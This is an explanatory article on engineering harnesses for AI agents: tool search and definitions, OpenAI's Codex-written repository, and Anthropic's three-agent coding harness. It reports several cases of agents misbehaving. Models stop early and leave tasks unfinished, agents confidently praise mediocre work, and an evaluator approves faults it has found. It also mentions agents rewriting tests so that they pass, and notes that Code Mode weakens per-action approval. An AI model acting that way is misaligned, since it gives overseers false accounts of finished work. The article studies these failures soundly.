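OpenAI's documentation for its own version, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, recommends ordinary calls for a single lookup and for searches where each result should influence the next step. It also recommends them by default for actions that change data or need approval, because a person can then see each action separately.

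### Sample calls in definitions

A tool's schema leaves out many of the conventions for filling in its arguments. In Anthropic's example, the schema for a tool that creates support tickets requires only a title and describes the due date as text. The model has to guess whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", what a user's ID looks like, and whether a minor request needs the reporter's phone number.

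Developers can now add sample calls to the definition to answer such questions. One sample for the ticket tool reports a critical login failure, with full contact details and a four-hour deadline for a response. Another is a feature request that gives only the reporter's name and ID, and a third contains only a title. From these, the model can infer the date format and that urgent tickets need more detail.

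In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The post doesn't give the number of tasks or the model. Samples also make every definition longer, which wastes tokens on tools with one obvious argument or a familiar format such as an email address. Anthropic suggests one to five samples per tool, and only where the schema leaves the correct usage unclear.

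Other research suggests that the wording of tool definitions can cause errors. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) catalogues faults in the descriptions that MCP servers supply and reports a 73% rate of repeated tool names. In a controlled experiment, changing the descriptions significantly affected which tool a model chose. Faults in describing what a tool does had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

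### Why interfaces for programmers suit models badly

Many tools are thin wrappers around an API, the interface that a service offers to other programs. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, uses an address book to show why this often works badly. An ordinary program can fetch every contact and check them one by one, because computer memory is plentiful. A model that calls `list_contacts` has to read every entry, and each one takes up space in its context window. A tool called `search_contacts` would return only the relevant entries.

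A programmer can read an interface's documentation, experiment, and then write code that makes the same call correctly every time. A model starts each session with only the tool's definition and has to work out the call again. It may also miscopy an identifier made of a long string of random characters, which a program would copy exactly. Anthropic found that replacing such identifiers with meaningful names, or even simple numbers, made Claude more precise when retrieving information.

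Anthropic therefore recommends a few tools that each handle a whole task. Instead of separate tools to list users, list events and create an event, a developer could offer one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. One `get_customer_context` tool could replace three that fetch a customer's profile, transactions and notes. Each merged tool replaces several calls with one, which gives the agent fewer chances to make a mistake.

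Tools should also have distinct names. Prefixes such as `asana_search` and `jira_search` help a model tell services apart, and an argument called `user_id` is clearer than one called `user`. Anthropic found that its test results depended on whether the service's name came at the start or the end of the tool's name, and that the better position varied between models.

Tool results should be short. A detailed result for a Slack conversation took 206 tokens, and a concise one took 72. The concise version left out the identifiers that an agent needs to fetch replies, so Anthropic suggests letting the agent choose between the two. Claude Code limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. When a tool cuts a result short or rejects a call, its message should include a next step for the model, such as running a narrower search.

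Developers who follow the advice to offer fewer tools may still need a feature for searching thousands of them, because a company can merge only the tools it controls. An agent connected to dozens of outside MCP servers has to accept their tools as they are. Programmatic calling creates a practical conflict, because a model easily reads a short summary in plain words, while a script needs predictable fields that it can filter and add up. For scripts, both Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers to document exactly what each tool returns.

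### Testing tools with agents

Since developers can't easily predict which tools a model will have trouble using, Anthropic recommends testing them with agents. Claude Code can generate dozens of realistic tasks, each with an answer that a grader can check. A good task describes a problem and leaves the method open. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer was charged three times for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and determine whether other customers were affected. A weaker version gives the agent the search term and customer number, so it hardly tests whether the agent can work out what to search for.

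The developer then gives each task to a separate agent and records its accuracy, running time, tool calls, tokens and errors. Many repeated calls may mean that the pages of results are too small, while frequent argument errors suggest an unclear tool description. Anthropic also asks the agents for feedback on the tools, but warns that what they leave out can matter more than what they mention, so developers should read the transcripts too. Transcripts would probably reveal a fault like the one Anthropic found when it launched web search. Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool description.

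Next, the developer pastes the transcripts into Claude Code and asks it to improve the tools. Anthropic tested the new versions on tasks it had held back, to check that they did not merely suit the tasks used to guide the rewriting. This process produced further gains over the original versions of its internal Slack and Asana tools, some of which its researchers had written by hand. Anthropic tested the tools only with its own models and data, so another model might need different wording.

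### Tools that accept plain language

Jin and colleagues went further and hid schemas from the main agent. Their system, HEART, stores 25,519 tools and retrieves only the relevant ones for each task. Each tool is wrapped by a language model to form what they call a tool primitive. The main agent writes a request in plain language, and the wrapper turns it into correct arguments, runs the tool and returns the result. Three further roles plan the task, fill in the details of each request and check every result. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, plays all the roles.

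On ToolBench, a test with more than 16,000 real APIs, HEART completed 75.1% of tasks. The best-scoring commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 73.4%. When Jin and colleagues removed the tool store and the wrappers, HEART's score fell to 16.1%, and they conclude that the plain-language interface is HEART's most important part. But they removed both at once, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of wrappers from that of retrieving tools on demand. The drop also mainly reflects how badly an 8-billion-parameter model handles raw schemas, since GPT-4, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 57% and 73% without wrappers.

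HEART uses more tokens than a single model because several models handle each step. On retail customer-service tasks, it needed about 21,700 tokens per task, roughly three times as many as GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It still cost only 1.5 cents per task, compared with 11 or 12 cents for those models, because Qwen3-8B is cheap. With GPT-5.4 in every role, HEART cost 31 cents per task, compared with 12 cents for GPT-5.4 alone, but it raised the success rate from 70% to 86%.

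These results support Anthropic's general approach of loading tools on demand and making them easier for a model to use, but HEART differs from Anthropic's features in too many ways for the results to confirm the company's figures.

### What OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare offer

By late 2026, tool search was common in coding agents. It is on by default in Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although older models and some configurations still load every definition. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex defers tools from MCP servers by default. Another agent, Hermes, defers outside tools only when their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window.

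OpenAI offers developers both tool search and programmatic calling. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends sorting tools into groups of fewer than ten. At first the model receives only each group's name and description, and it loads the tools inside when it needs them. If a developer defers a single tool outside any group, the model still receives that tool's name and description, so the saving is smaller. Programmatic calling arrived with GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Programmatic Tool Calling*). It runs JavaScript in an isolated environment without direct network access. A running script can't search for tools, so the model must first load every tool the script will need.

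In March, Cocirio and Schmid (2026) announced in *Gemini API tooling updates* that developers could combine Google's built-in tools, such as Google Search, with their own functions in a single request. The Gemini API can also pass one tool's results to another automatically, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini API with multi-tool chaining and context circulation*. Developers no longer have to handle each step separately, but combining tools does not shorten their definitions.

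Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, uses code to handle tool definitions as well as results. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server that gives agents access to more than 2,500 Cloudflare operations through two tools. The model writes code for `search` to look through the full list of operations and return the few it needs, then writes code for `execute` to call them. In Carey's example, an agent found and inspected a website's protections against denial-of-service attacks in four tool calls.

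The two definitions take about 1,000 tokens, however many operations Cloudflare adds. Carey estimates that defining every operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Glama's directory page, *Cloudflare MCP Server*, gives a figure of 244,000 for the server with Code Mode switched off. The saving is over 99% on either figure.

Code Mode makes approval harder, because a harness that prompts the user before each tool call prompts only once for a call to `execute`, even if the code inside changes dozens of settings. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* warns that its software has no lasting approval step for individual operations, so developers have to check permissions and request any required approval in the code that carries out each operation.

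## OpenAI's software product with no handwritten code

Anthropic and Cloudflare redesigned the tools that agents use, while a team at OpenAI organized an entire software project around its agent, Codex. The team's rule was that people would write none of the code, so Codex wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the scripts that manage the project. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer on the team, described the experiment in *Harness Engineering*, a February 2026 post on OpenAI's website.

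The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository (the store of a project's files and their change history). Five months later it contained about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or proposed changes, into the main version. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. The team estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

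The million lines include documentation and internal tools, so the total is a poor measure of the size of the product, a desktop application with a cloud backend. There were also too many lines for people to read them all. Each merged change added about 670 lines on average, and the team merged 3.5 changes per engineer per day, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to keep up.

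When Codex failed at something, the engineers usually worked out which tool, document or check it lacked and had Codex build it, instead of telling it to try harder.

### A short file that points to documents

Many coding agents load a file called `AGENTS.md` at the start of each run. The team first put all its guidance into one large `AGENTS.md`, and Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed. The file took up context that Codex needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents. The team marked so many rules as important that Codex could not tell which mattered, so it copied nearby code instead. The rules went out of date and people stopped maintaining them. A program also cannot easily check one long text for gaps, stale passages or missing links.

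The replacement has about 100 lines and mostly lists where to find things. Shortened, the layout looks like this:

```
AGENTS.md             short guide, loaded at the start of each run
ARCHITECTURE.md       map of the program's parts
docs/
  design-docs/        design decisions and the team's principles
  exec-plans/         current plans, finished plans, known debts
  product-specs/      what each feature should do
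  references/         notes on outside software
  QUALITY_SCORE.md    a grade for each part of the program
```

Codex opens the other files only when a task needs them, as with tool search. The documents are stored in the same repository as the code, so they share its version history. Automatic checks look for broken structure and missing links, and a scheduled agent compares the documents with the code and proposes corrections.

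A decision that engineers reach in a chat has no effect on Codex until someone records it in the repository. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network call with no timeout. From the chat where the alert appears, he can ask Codex to add the timeout and to update the reliability document to require one for every network call. The repository also records who is on the team and who the pilot customers are.

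Outside evidence on instruction files is less encouraging. *Skill Issue* (Kyle, 2026), a post from the software company HumanLayer, summarises an ETH Zurich study of 138 such files. Files written by models made agents perform worse and raised costs by more than 20%, while files written by people improved performance by about 4%. Overviews of the code did not help, because agents found their way around without them. Since Codex wrote OpenAI's files too, the short map may contribute little by itself. The documents it points to could still be useful, because they record decisions and requirements that an agent cannot work out from the code.

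### Access to the running application

As Codex produced more changes, the engineers ran out of time to test them, so they enabled Codex to do much of the testing. Each task gets its own copy of the code and its own running copy of the application. Codex can use Chrome's developer tools to click through the interface, take screenshots and inspect the structure of a page. It can also query the application's logs, which record events, and its metrics and traces, which show how long each operation took. The harness discards this setup when the task ends.

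An engineer can ask Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure the startup time, change the code and measure again. Single runs often last more than six hours, many of them overnight.

The tools had to use little context. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team had connected an MCP server for controlling the application, but he wanted only about three of its functions, and the definitions of all of them took up context. A colleague replaced it with a small command-line program. The team also wrapped its test commands in a script that prints only failures. According to Kyle, HumanLayer did the same after 4,000 lines of output from passing tests flooded its agent's context window and the agent lost track of its task.

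### Code checks with repair instructions

Documentation alone did not keep the code consistent, so the team enforced many of its rules with linters, programs that inspect code without running it. The team divided the application into business areas, such as settings, each with the same six layers, from data types to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction, and a linter rejects code that breaks this rule. Other linters limit file size, enforce naming rules and require log entries in a standard format.

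Because Codex wrote these linters for the project, the engineers could choose the wording of the error messages. An ordinary linter might report only that a dependency is forbidden. One of the team's messages also includes instructions for fixing the problem, perhaps by moving the shared code into a lower layer. The model receives the message as a tool result only when it applies, so it takes up no context before then. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, calls this "a positive kind of prompt injection".

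Böckeler, an engineer at the consulting firm Thoughtworks, separates guides, which steer an agent before it acts, from sensors, which check its work afterwards. OpenAI's documents are guides and its linters are sensors. An agent with only sensors keeps making and correcting the same mistakes, and a team with only guides never learns whether its rules work. Sensors such as linters and tests cost little to run and give the same result each time, unlike reviews by a language model, which cost more and vary.

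The resulting structure is very strict for a small team. The repository has about 500 packages, and Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. Codex has more freedom within each package. For instance, it must validate data where the data enters the program, but the team did not prescribe how. Codex tends to use a library called Zod.

### Review and cleanup by agents

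Before merging a change, Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until they have no more objections. At first this process sometimes did not finish. The agent that had written the code acted on every comment; Lopopolo told Latent Space that it was "willing to be bullied". The engineers then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and leave out minor points, and let the writing agent postpone or reject comments.

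People can review a change but do not have to. By April most human review happened after merging, with Lopopolo reading samples to see where the agents were struggling. The reviewing agents may share the writing agent's misreadings, so their approvals are weaker evidence that a change is correct than those of independent reviewers.

Codex also copies patterns already in the repository, so poor ones spread. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but this could not keep pace with the growing volume of code. The engineers wrote down firm rules, such as using shared packages instead of writing the same helper function again. Scheduled agents now search for violations and propose small corrections, most of which a person can check in under a minute.

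### One bug, from prompt to merged fix

By February, Codex could go from a bug report to a merged fix with one prompt. Suppose a tester reports that the application forgets a setting when it restarts. Codex checks the current state of the code, starts its own copy of the application, changes the setting and restarts that copy. The setting is gone, and Codex records a video of the failure.

It then searches the logs, finds that the application never saved the setting, and edits the code. If the edit breaks the rule on layers, the linter's message includes the correct place for the new code. Codex restarts the application, repeats the test and records a second video, which shows that the setting is now saved. Next it opens a pull request, answers comments from agents and people, repairs any failed build and merges the change. It involves a person only if the fix requires judgment, for example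 if two documents conflict on whether the application should save this setting.

The steps are those that Lopopolo lists, though the bug is invented. He warns that they depend heavily on how this repository is set up and should not be assumed to work in other projects without similar investment. After the fix is merged, a person still has to prepare the release, and someone has to approve a quick test of the application before the release goes out to users.

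### What the experiment cost

Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. If the whole five months went ten times faster than writing the code by hand, the remaining three and a half must have gone about fourteen times faster. The early weeks went into building tools that Codex later used, so a team with a short project might never make up that time.

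New models created more work for the engineers. After GPT-5.3 arrived with the ability to run commands in the background, Codex became less likely to wait for slow builds, so the engineers tried several build tools in a week until builds finished in under a minute.

The team kept few checks that can block a merge, and often dealt with unreliable tests by rerunning them later. Lopopolo reasons that agents can correct a mistake with little effort, while waiting for a person holds up a lot of work. He concedes that this approach would be irresponsible in a project with less output. It also helps that a person controls the releases, because on a website that publishes every merged change immediately, users would run into a mistake before any agent corrected it.

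Latent Space estimates that using a billion tokens a day, as Lopopolo recommends, costs roughly $2,000 to $3,000. OpenAI's engineers have no usage limits, and the estimate of a tenth covers only time. The team held a 45-minute meeting every day to share what had changed, and Lopopolo said he often lost track of the state of the code. Nobody on the team knows whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

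The next limit was the engineers' attention. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that most engineers could manage three to five Codex sessions before switching between them became painful. They built Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts any agent that stalls. On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged changes rose sixfold in three weeks, though that count doesn't measure whether each change was worth making. The engineers gave up the chance to correct an agent partway through, and some results missed the goal entirely. Ambiguous problems still needed an engineer working directly with Codex.

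### Who coined "harness engineering"

*My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026), published six days before OpenAI's post, used "harness engineering" for the habit of responding to each agent mistake with a change that prevents it from happening again. The change may be a line in `AGENTS.md` or a new tool, such as a script that takes screenshots. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, did not know of an accepted term for this and offered to adopt another if one existed.

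Others name Viv Trivedy, who works at the agent software company LangChain. Kyle and Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, both credit him with coining the phrase, but neither gives a date. PALO IT's *Beyond the prompt* credits Hashimoto and places Trivedy's essay on the subject a month later. In June 2026, Trivedy wrote in *Harness Engineering Notes From Shipping Real Agents* (Viv, 2026) that he had been doing harness engineering "since last year", which doesn't show when he began using the name.

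OpenAI's post helped to spread the phrase "harness engineering", but the word "harness" appears only once below the post's title. Böckeler noticed this in a February memo, also called *Harness Engineering*, and guessed that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto's post. Kyle adds that the one use refers to software for running tests.

In this phrase, "harness" also means more than the software that runs the agent's loop. Böckeler distinguishes the part that comes with a coding agent from an outer harness that users build for their own project. Codex supplied the built-in part, and most of what Lopopolo describes belongs to the outer harness.

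The practice may be much older than the name. innerloopai's *There Are No New Engineering Disciplines* (2026) describes a document-search system from 2023 that already had routing, monitoring and three levels of testing around its model. It compares the new phrase to "DevOps", which named work that Amazon had been doing for years. It acknowledges that agents raise some new problems, such as an agent that is told to make a test pass and rewrites the test instead of fixing the code.

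### The claim that engineers' work has moved

Lopopolo concludes that building software still takes discipline, but that engineers now apply it mainly to the tools, rules and feedback around the code. People on his team set priorities, turned users' comments into requirements and judged results. Osmani claims more broadly that most of the room for improvement is in the harness, and that a decent model with a great harness does better than a great model with a bad one.

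Osmani's main evidence is Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. According to Kyle, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 33rd in Claude Code and about fifth in another harness. The model was the same, so the harness mattered. But a small difference in score can produce a large jump in rank if many entries are close together, and comparing harnesses doesn't show how much a better model would have gained.

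The OpenAI team's figures show that the model also mattered a great deal. At the end of December each engineer was merging about 3.5 changes a day. In January, with GPT-5.2 and no other work on the repository, each merged between five and ten a day, Lopopolo told Latent Space. The new model thus seems to have raised output by at least 40%, and perhaps nearly tripled it, although the engineers were also becoming more practised. The team had already spent four months preparing the repository, so the model's effect can't be separated from the effect of that work.

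The rule against handwritten code forced the engineers to work on other things. The experiment shows that this way of working is possible, but not whether engineers who were free to write some of the code would have finished sooner.

OpenAI had no comparison team building the same product by hand, or with Codex and an ordinary repository. The one-tenth figure is the team's own estimate, and Lopopolo does not explain how they made it. The nearest thing to a comparison is an informal test described in frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, by Alex Kotliarskyi, who built Symphony. He ran Symphony on a simple to-do application that had not been specially prepared for agents. The agents kept breaking one another's work, got stuck on conflicting changes and struggled to run the application. But he had also told an agent to keep filing feature requests forever, which would strain a well-prepared project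 too.

Böckeler points out in her memo that OpenAI sells Codex and so has an interest in persuading people that agents can maintain code. Her main criticism is that the measures Lopopolo describes are aimed at the code's internal quality, and that he leaves out how the team verifies that the product does what it should. That is slightly too strong, since Codex does operate the application to confirm its fixes. But the videos it records show only that a fix worked in the recorded case, and Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs, failed releases or reverted changes.

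In her longer article, Böckeler calls the checking of behaviour the "elephant in the room". Most people who give their agents much freedom rely on tests the agents wrote, plus some manual testing, and she thinks the agents' tests are not yet good enough. No check can show that a program is correct unless someone has clearly specified what it should do.

She also doubts that older programs would benefit as much. OpenAI's team could impose its layers from the first day, and Lopopolo himself cautions against generalising the results, because the repository was new. Such checks are hardest to add to programs in the worst condition, which need them most. Böckeler compares adding them to an old program with running a code analyser on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by warnings.

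## Three cooperating agents for long coding runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's engineers stayed involved throughout their project, choosing the work and building whatever Codex lacked. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic wanted agents to build a complete application from a prompt of one to four sentences, without human help. *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran's account from March 2026, describes a harness with three agents: one plans, one writes the code and one tests the result. The harness produced a working application where a single agent had failed, but it cost more than 20 times as much. While Rajasekaran was still trying to simplify the harness, Anthropic released a model that seemed to make parts of it unnecessary.

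### Two ways that long runs failed

Models tend to lose track of a long task as the context window fills, and some also stop early. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its window. Anthropic's engineers call this "context anxiety".

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports the same behaviour in Devin, the company's coding agent. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished with plenty of its context window left, because it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition put reminders at the start and end of the prompt. It also enabled a window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally. The early stopping therefore seems to have depended more on the model's estimate of the remaining space than on how much text it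 had to read.

The second failure was biased self-assessment. When Rajasekaran asked agents to judge their own work, they praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no equivalent of a pass-or-fail software test. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, points to the shared context, since a model that grades its work in the same session still has in its context all the assumptions and reasoning that produced the work.

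Rajasekaran therefore gave the judging to a separate agent. This agent is also a language model and tends to rate other models' output leniently, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

### Compaction and context resets

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, and the same agent continues from there. Codex shortens its history in a similar way. A context reset clears the whole context window and starts a new agent with a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

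| | Compaction | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps | A summary of the earlier history | The handoff file |
| What it loses | Details missing from the summary | Everything that nobody wrote down |
| Early stopping | Can continue | Ended it in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Extra work | Writing the summary | Writing and reading the handoff, and coordinating sessions |

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) shows that a summary can lose details. An agent read eight reviews of organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Compaction then replaced more than 300,000 tokens of history with a summary of about 2,800. A search for six details in the summary found three facts central to the task, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but not three figures from appendix tables. The search was crude because it only matched strings such as "18", which could have appeared for another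 reason.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that losses can also build up when an agent summarises its earlier summaries, because each round can distort or omit more. A harness can avoid losing the details permanently by storing the full history outside the context window, as Anthropic's Managed Agents service does.

A reset depends even more on good notes. Cognition tried relying on the notes that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself, and Devin's performance fell. The model sometimes paraphrased its task and left out important details, and it could not predict what it would need later.

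Anthropic's earlier harness, from November 2025, used a stricter handoff, according to the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026). A first agent turned the user's request into a list of features, each with a field showing whether it passed its tests. Every later session read a progress file, checked that the application still ran, and chose one feature that had not passed. It built that feature, tried it in a browser, saved the code and updated the list. A new agent could continue without knowing anything about the previous conversation. The list was in JSON because the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary text.

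### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Rajasekaran began by separating building from judging in web design. A generator built a page, and an evaluator opened it in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique for the next version. The scores covered design coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use. Coherence and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two.

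This went on for five to 15 rounds and could take four hours. In one run, the generator had made a polished dark page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. On the tenth it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery, with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, were better than pages made without the criteria, because the generator had the criteria in its own prompt.

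For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expands the user's short prompt into a specification. Its instructions are to propose an ambitious set of features and outline the technical design, but not to detail the implementation, because a mistake there could spread through everything built on it. Wilson says the earlier harness had this problem. Its first agent could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out any bad decisions in the list.

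The generator builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal for excessive scope, weak tests and missing cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. Their agreement, called a sprint contract, turns the planner's loose description into behaviour that an agent can test. One contract, for a level editor, had 27 criteria.

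After the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application's features as a user would. It also tests the server and the database. It then scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a report of the faults.

*How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post on Rajasekaran's work, quotes two of these reports. In one, a tool for filling a rectangle filled only the points where the user started and stopped dragging. Code for filling the whole area existed, but releasing the mouse did not run it. In the other, the server read the word "reorder" in a web address as an animation frame number and rejected the request. Prabaker says a fault like the second had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of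 code separately.

The evaluator doesn't receive the generator's reasoning. Prabaker's team tried including it but preferred a structured handoff, because the reasoning can pass the generator's mistaken confidence on to the evaluator.

### Tuning an evaluator that passed faulty work

Claude was a poor tester at first. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Prabaker and Wilson add that early versions put off fixing bugs they had found.

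Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for decisions a person would have made differently, and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

This process brings the evaluator closer to Rajasekaran's own judgment. Rajasekaran gives no figures for how many faults it still missed, or how often it failed good work. Making the evaluator so demanding could well have caused it to fail good work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing all of them leads to needless code. OpenAI's team had a similar problem before it told its reviewing agents to lean towards merging.

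### One prompt, two game makers

Rajasekaran told a single agent and the full harness, in the same prompt, to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Play mode | Characters appear but do not respond to input | Playable, with some faults |

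The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code connecting the characters to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

In the full harness, the planner expanded the prompt into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation and a built-in assistant for designing levels. The character moved this time, but it overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked part of a level. Neither program made it clear that users should create characters before trying to fill a level.

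The result doesn't depend much on Rajasekaran's taste, because anyone can check whether a character moves when the player presses a key. The judgment that the second program looked more polished is weaker evidence, because Rajasekaran had designed the harness and knew which program came from it. There was also only one run of each kind, so we can't tell how often either would succeed.

The unequal budgets also weaken the comparison. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times. If one run in ten produced a playable game, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. Someone would still have to try all 22 programs to find a playable one, which is much of the evaluator's job. A single agent with browser access and instructions to keep testing for six hours would have been another useful comparison.

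The comparison also can't separate the effects of the planner, the sprints and the evaluator, because the harness added all three at once. It does show that the harness could produce a much larger working program than a single agent did in one attempt. Prabaker presents the harness as an expensive experiment rather than a sensible default, and Wilson says the full pattern mainly suits new projects unless developers adapt it.

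### What newer models made unnecessary

Context resets were the first part to go. Anthropic had added them for Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when its engineers ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the early stopping was gone. The three-agent harness therefore used one continuous session with automatic compaction. (In the talk, Prabaker instead dates the change to the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's written accounts agree on the earlier date.)

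Later models also seem to work better with compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Part of that rise must come from better searching and reasoning, but the flat result for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that its summaries also limited its score.

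Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the rest. The first attempt removed a lot at once, and the results got worse, but it was unclear which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then switched to removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 was released during this work and was better at planning, debugging and sustaining long tasks.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The planner stayed, because without it the generator started coding immediately and built a program with fewer features. Opus 4.6 could do more work reliably on its own, and the evaluator only added cost on that work. The evaluator still caught faults in parts near the limit of the model's ability.

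Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
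| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, and the two rounds of repairs they led to cost another $42.77. Together they account for 43% of the bill, which is a better measure of what the evaluator cost than the $10.39 alone.

The evaluator found that several central features were display-only. Users could not drag clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the second build, the record button still captured no sound, and users could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. The finished program had a working mixer and arrangement view, and its built-in agent could compose a short piece from prompts. The music was poor, and the evaluator could do little to improve it because Claude cannot hear.

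### Testing whether a part is still needed

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that developers should keep testing these assumptions as models improve. The resets and the sprints fit this account. Anthropic has since removed far more from Claude Code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the product's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The article also advises against giving examples of tool use, because they narrow what the newest models try. For those models, this reverses Anthropic's earlier advice to add sample calls to the definitions of complicated tools.

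The evaluator has lasted longer. Martin describes features in Claude Code and Managed Agents that let an agent finish only when a separate model, with its own context, confirms that the work meets a stated goal. He used one of these features with Opus 4.7 and an even stronger model. Some other parts of a harness aren't there to compensate for weak models. For example, a harness may ask the user before an action that is hard to reverse because the user should make that decision, however capable the model is.

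The evidence that the sprints became unnecessary is thinner than it looks. Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the average score of model *m* in harness *h*. The value of a part to that model is

*V*(*m*) = *S*(*m*, with the part) − *S*(*m*, without it).

A developer can show that a new model made the part unnecessary if *V* is clearly positive for the old model and close to zero for the new one. That takes four measurements with the same tasks, budget and grader, and enough trials to separate a real difference from chance. Rajasekaran's two detailed runs used Opus 4.5 with sprints to build a game maker, and Opus 4.6 without sprints to build a music program. Because the model, task and harness all changed, the lower cost of the second run is weak evidence about the sprints. The case for dropping resets is better because Anthropic changed only the model, though it published no scores.

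In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on four harnesses, using the same model throughout. They disabled each part in turn on one set of tasks and used the results to decide the order of removal. They then removed more and more parts on a separate set of tasks, with three trials per task. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, succeeded on 29.4% of its tasks with all 27 parts, 35.0% with only three, and 14.4% with none. The gain may be partly luck, since 35.0% was the best result among several reduced versions, but most of the parts clearly did little to help this model on these tasks. PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, did best with its whole harness, and one of its reduced versions used more tokens than the original.

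Removing parts of a harness one at a time can be misleading. If two parts do the same job, the agent may manage without either but not without both. Parts can also depend on each other, so removing one makes others less useful. In *Harness^2* (2026), a full harness raised a model's average score by 8.4 points. Removing its prompts, skills or scripts separately lowered the score by 1.5, 5.3 and 3.7 points. These add up to 10.5, so at least some of the parts must have been more useful together than alone. The test also left the rest of the harness unchanged, so it can't show whether developers could have made up for a missing part by adjusting the others.

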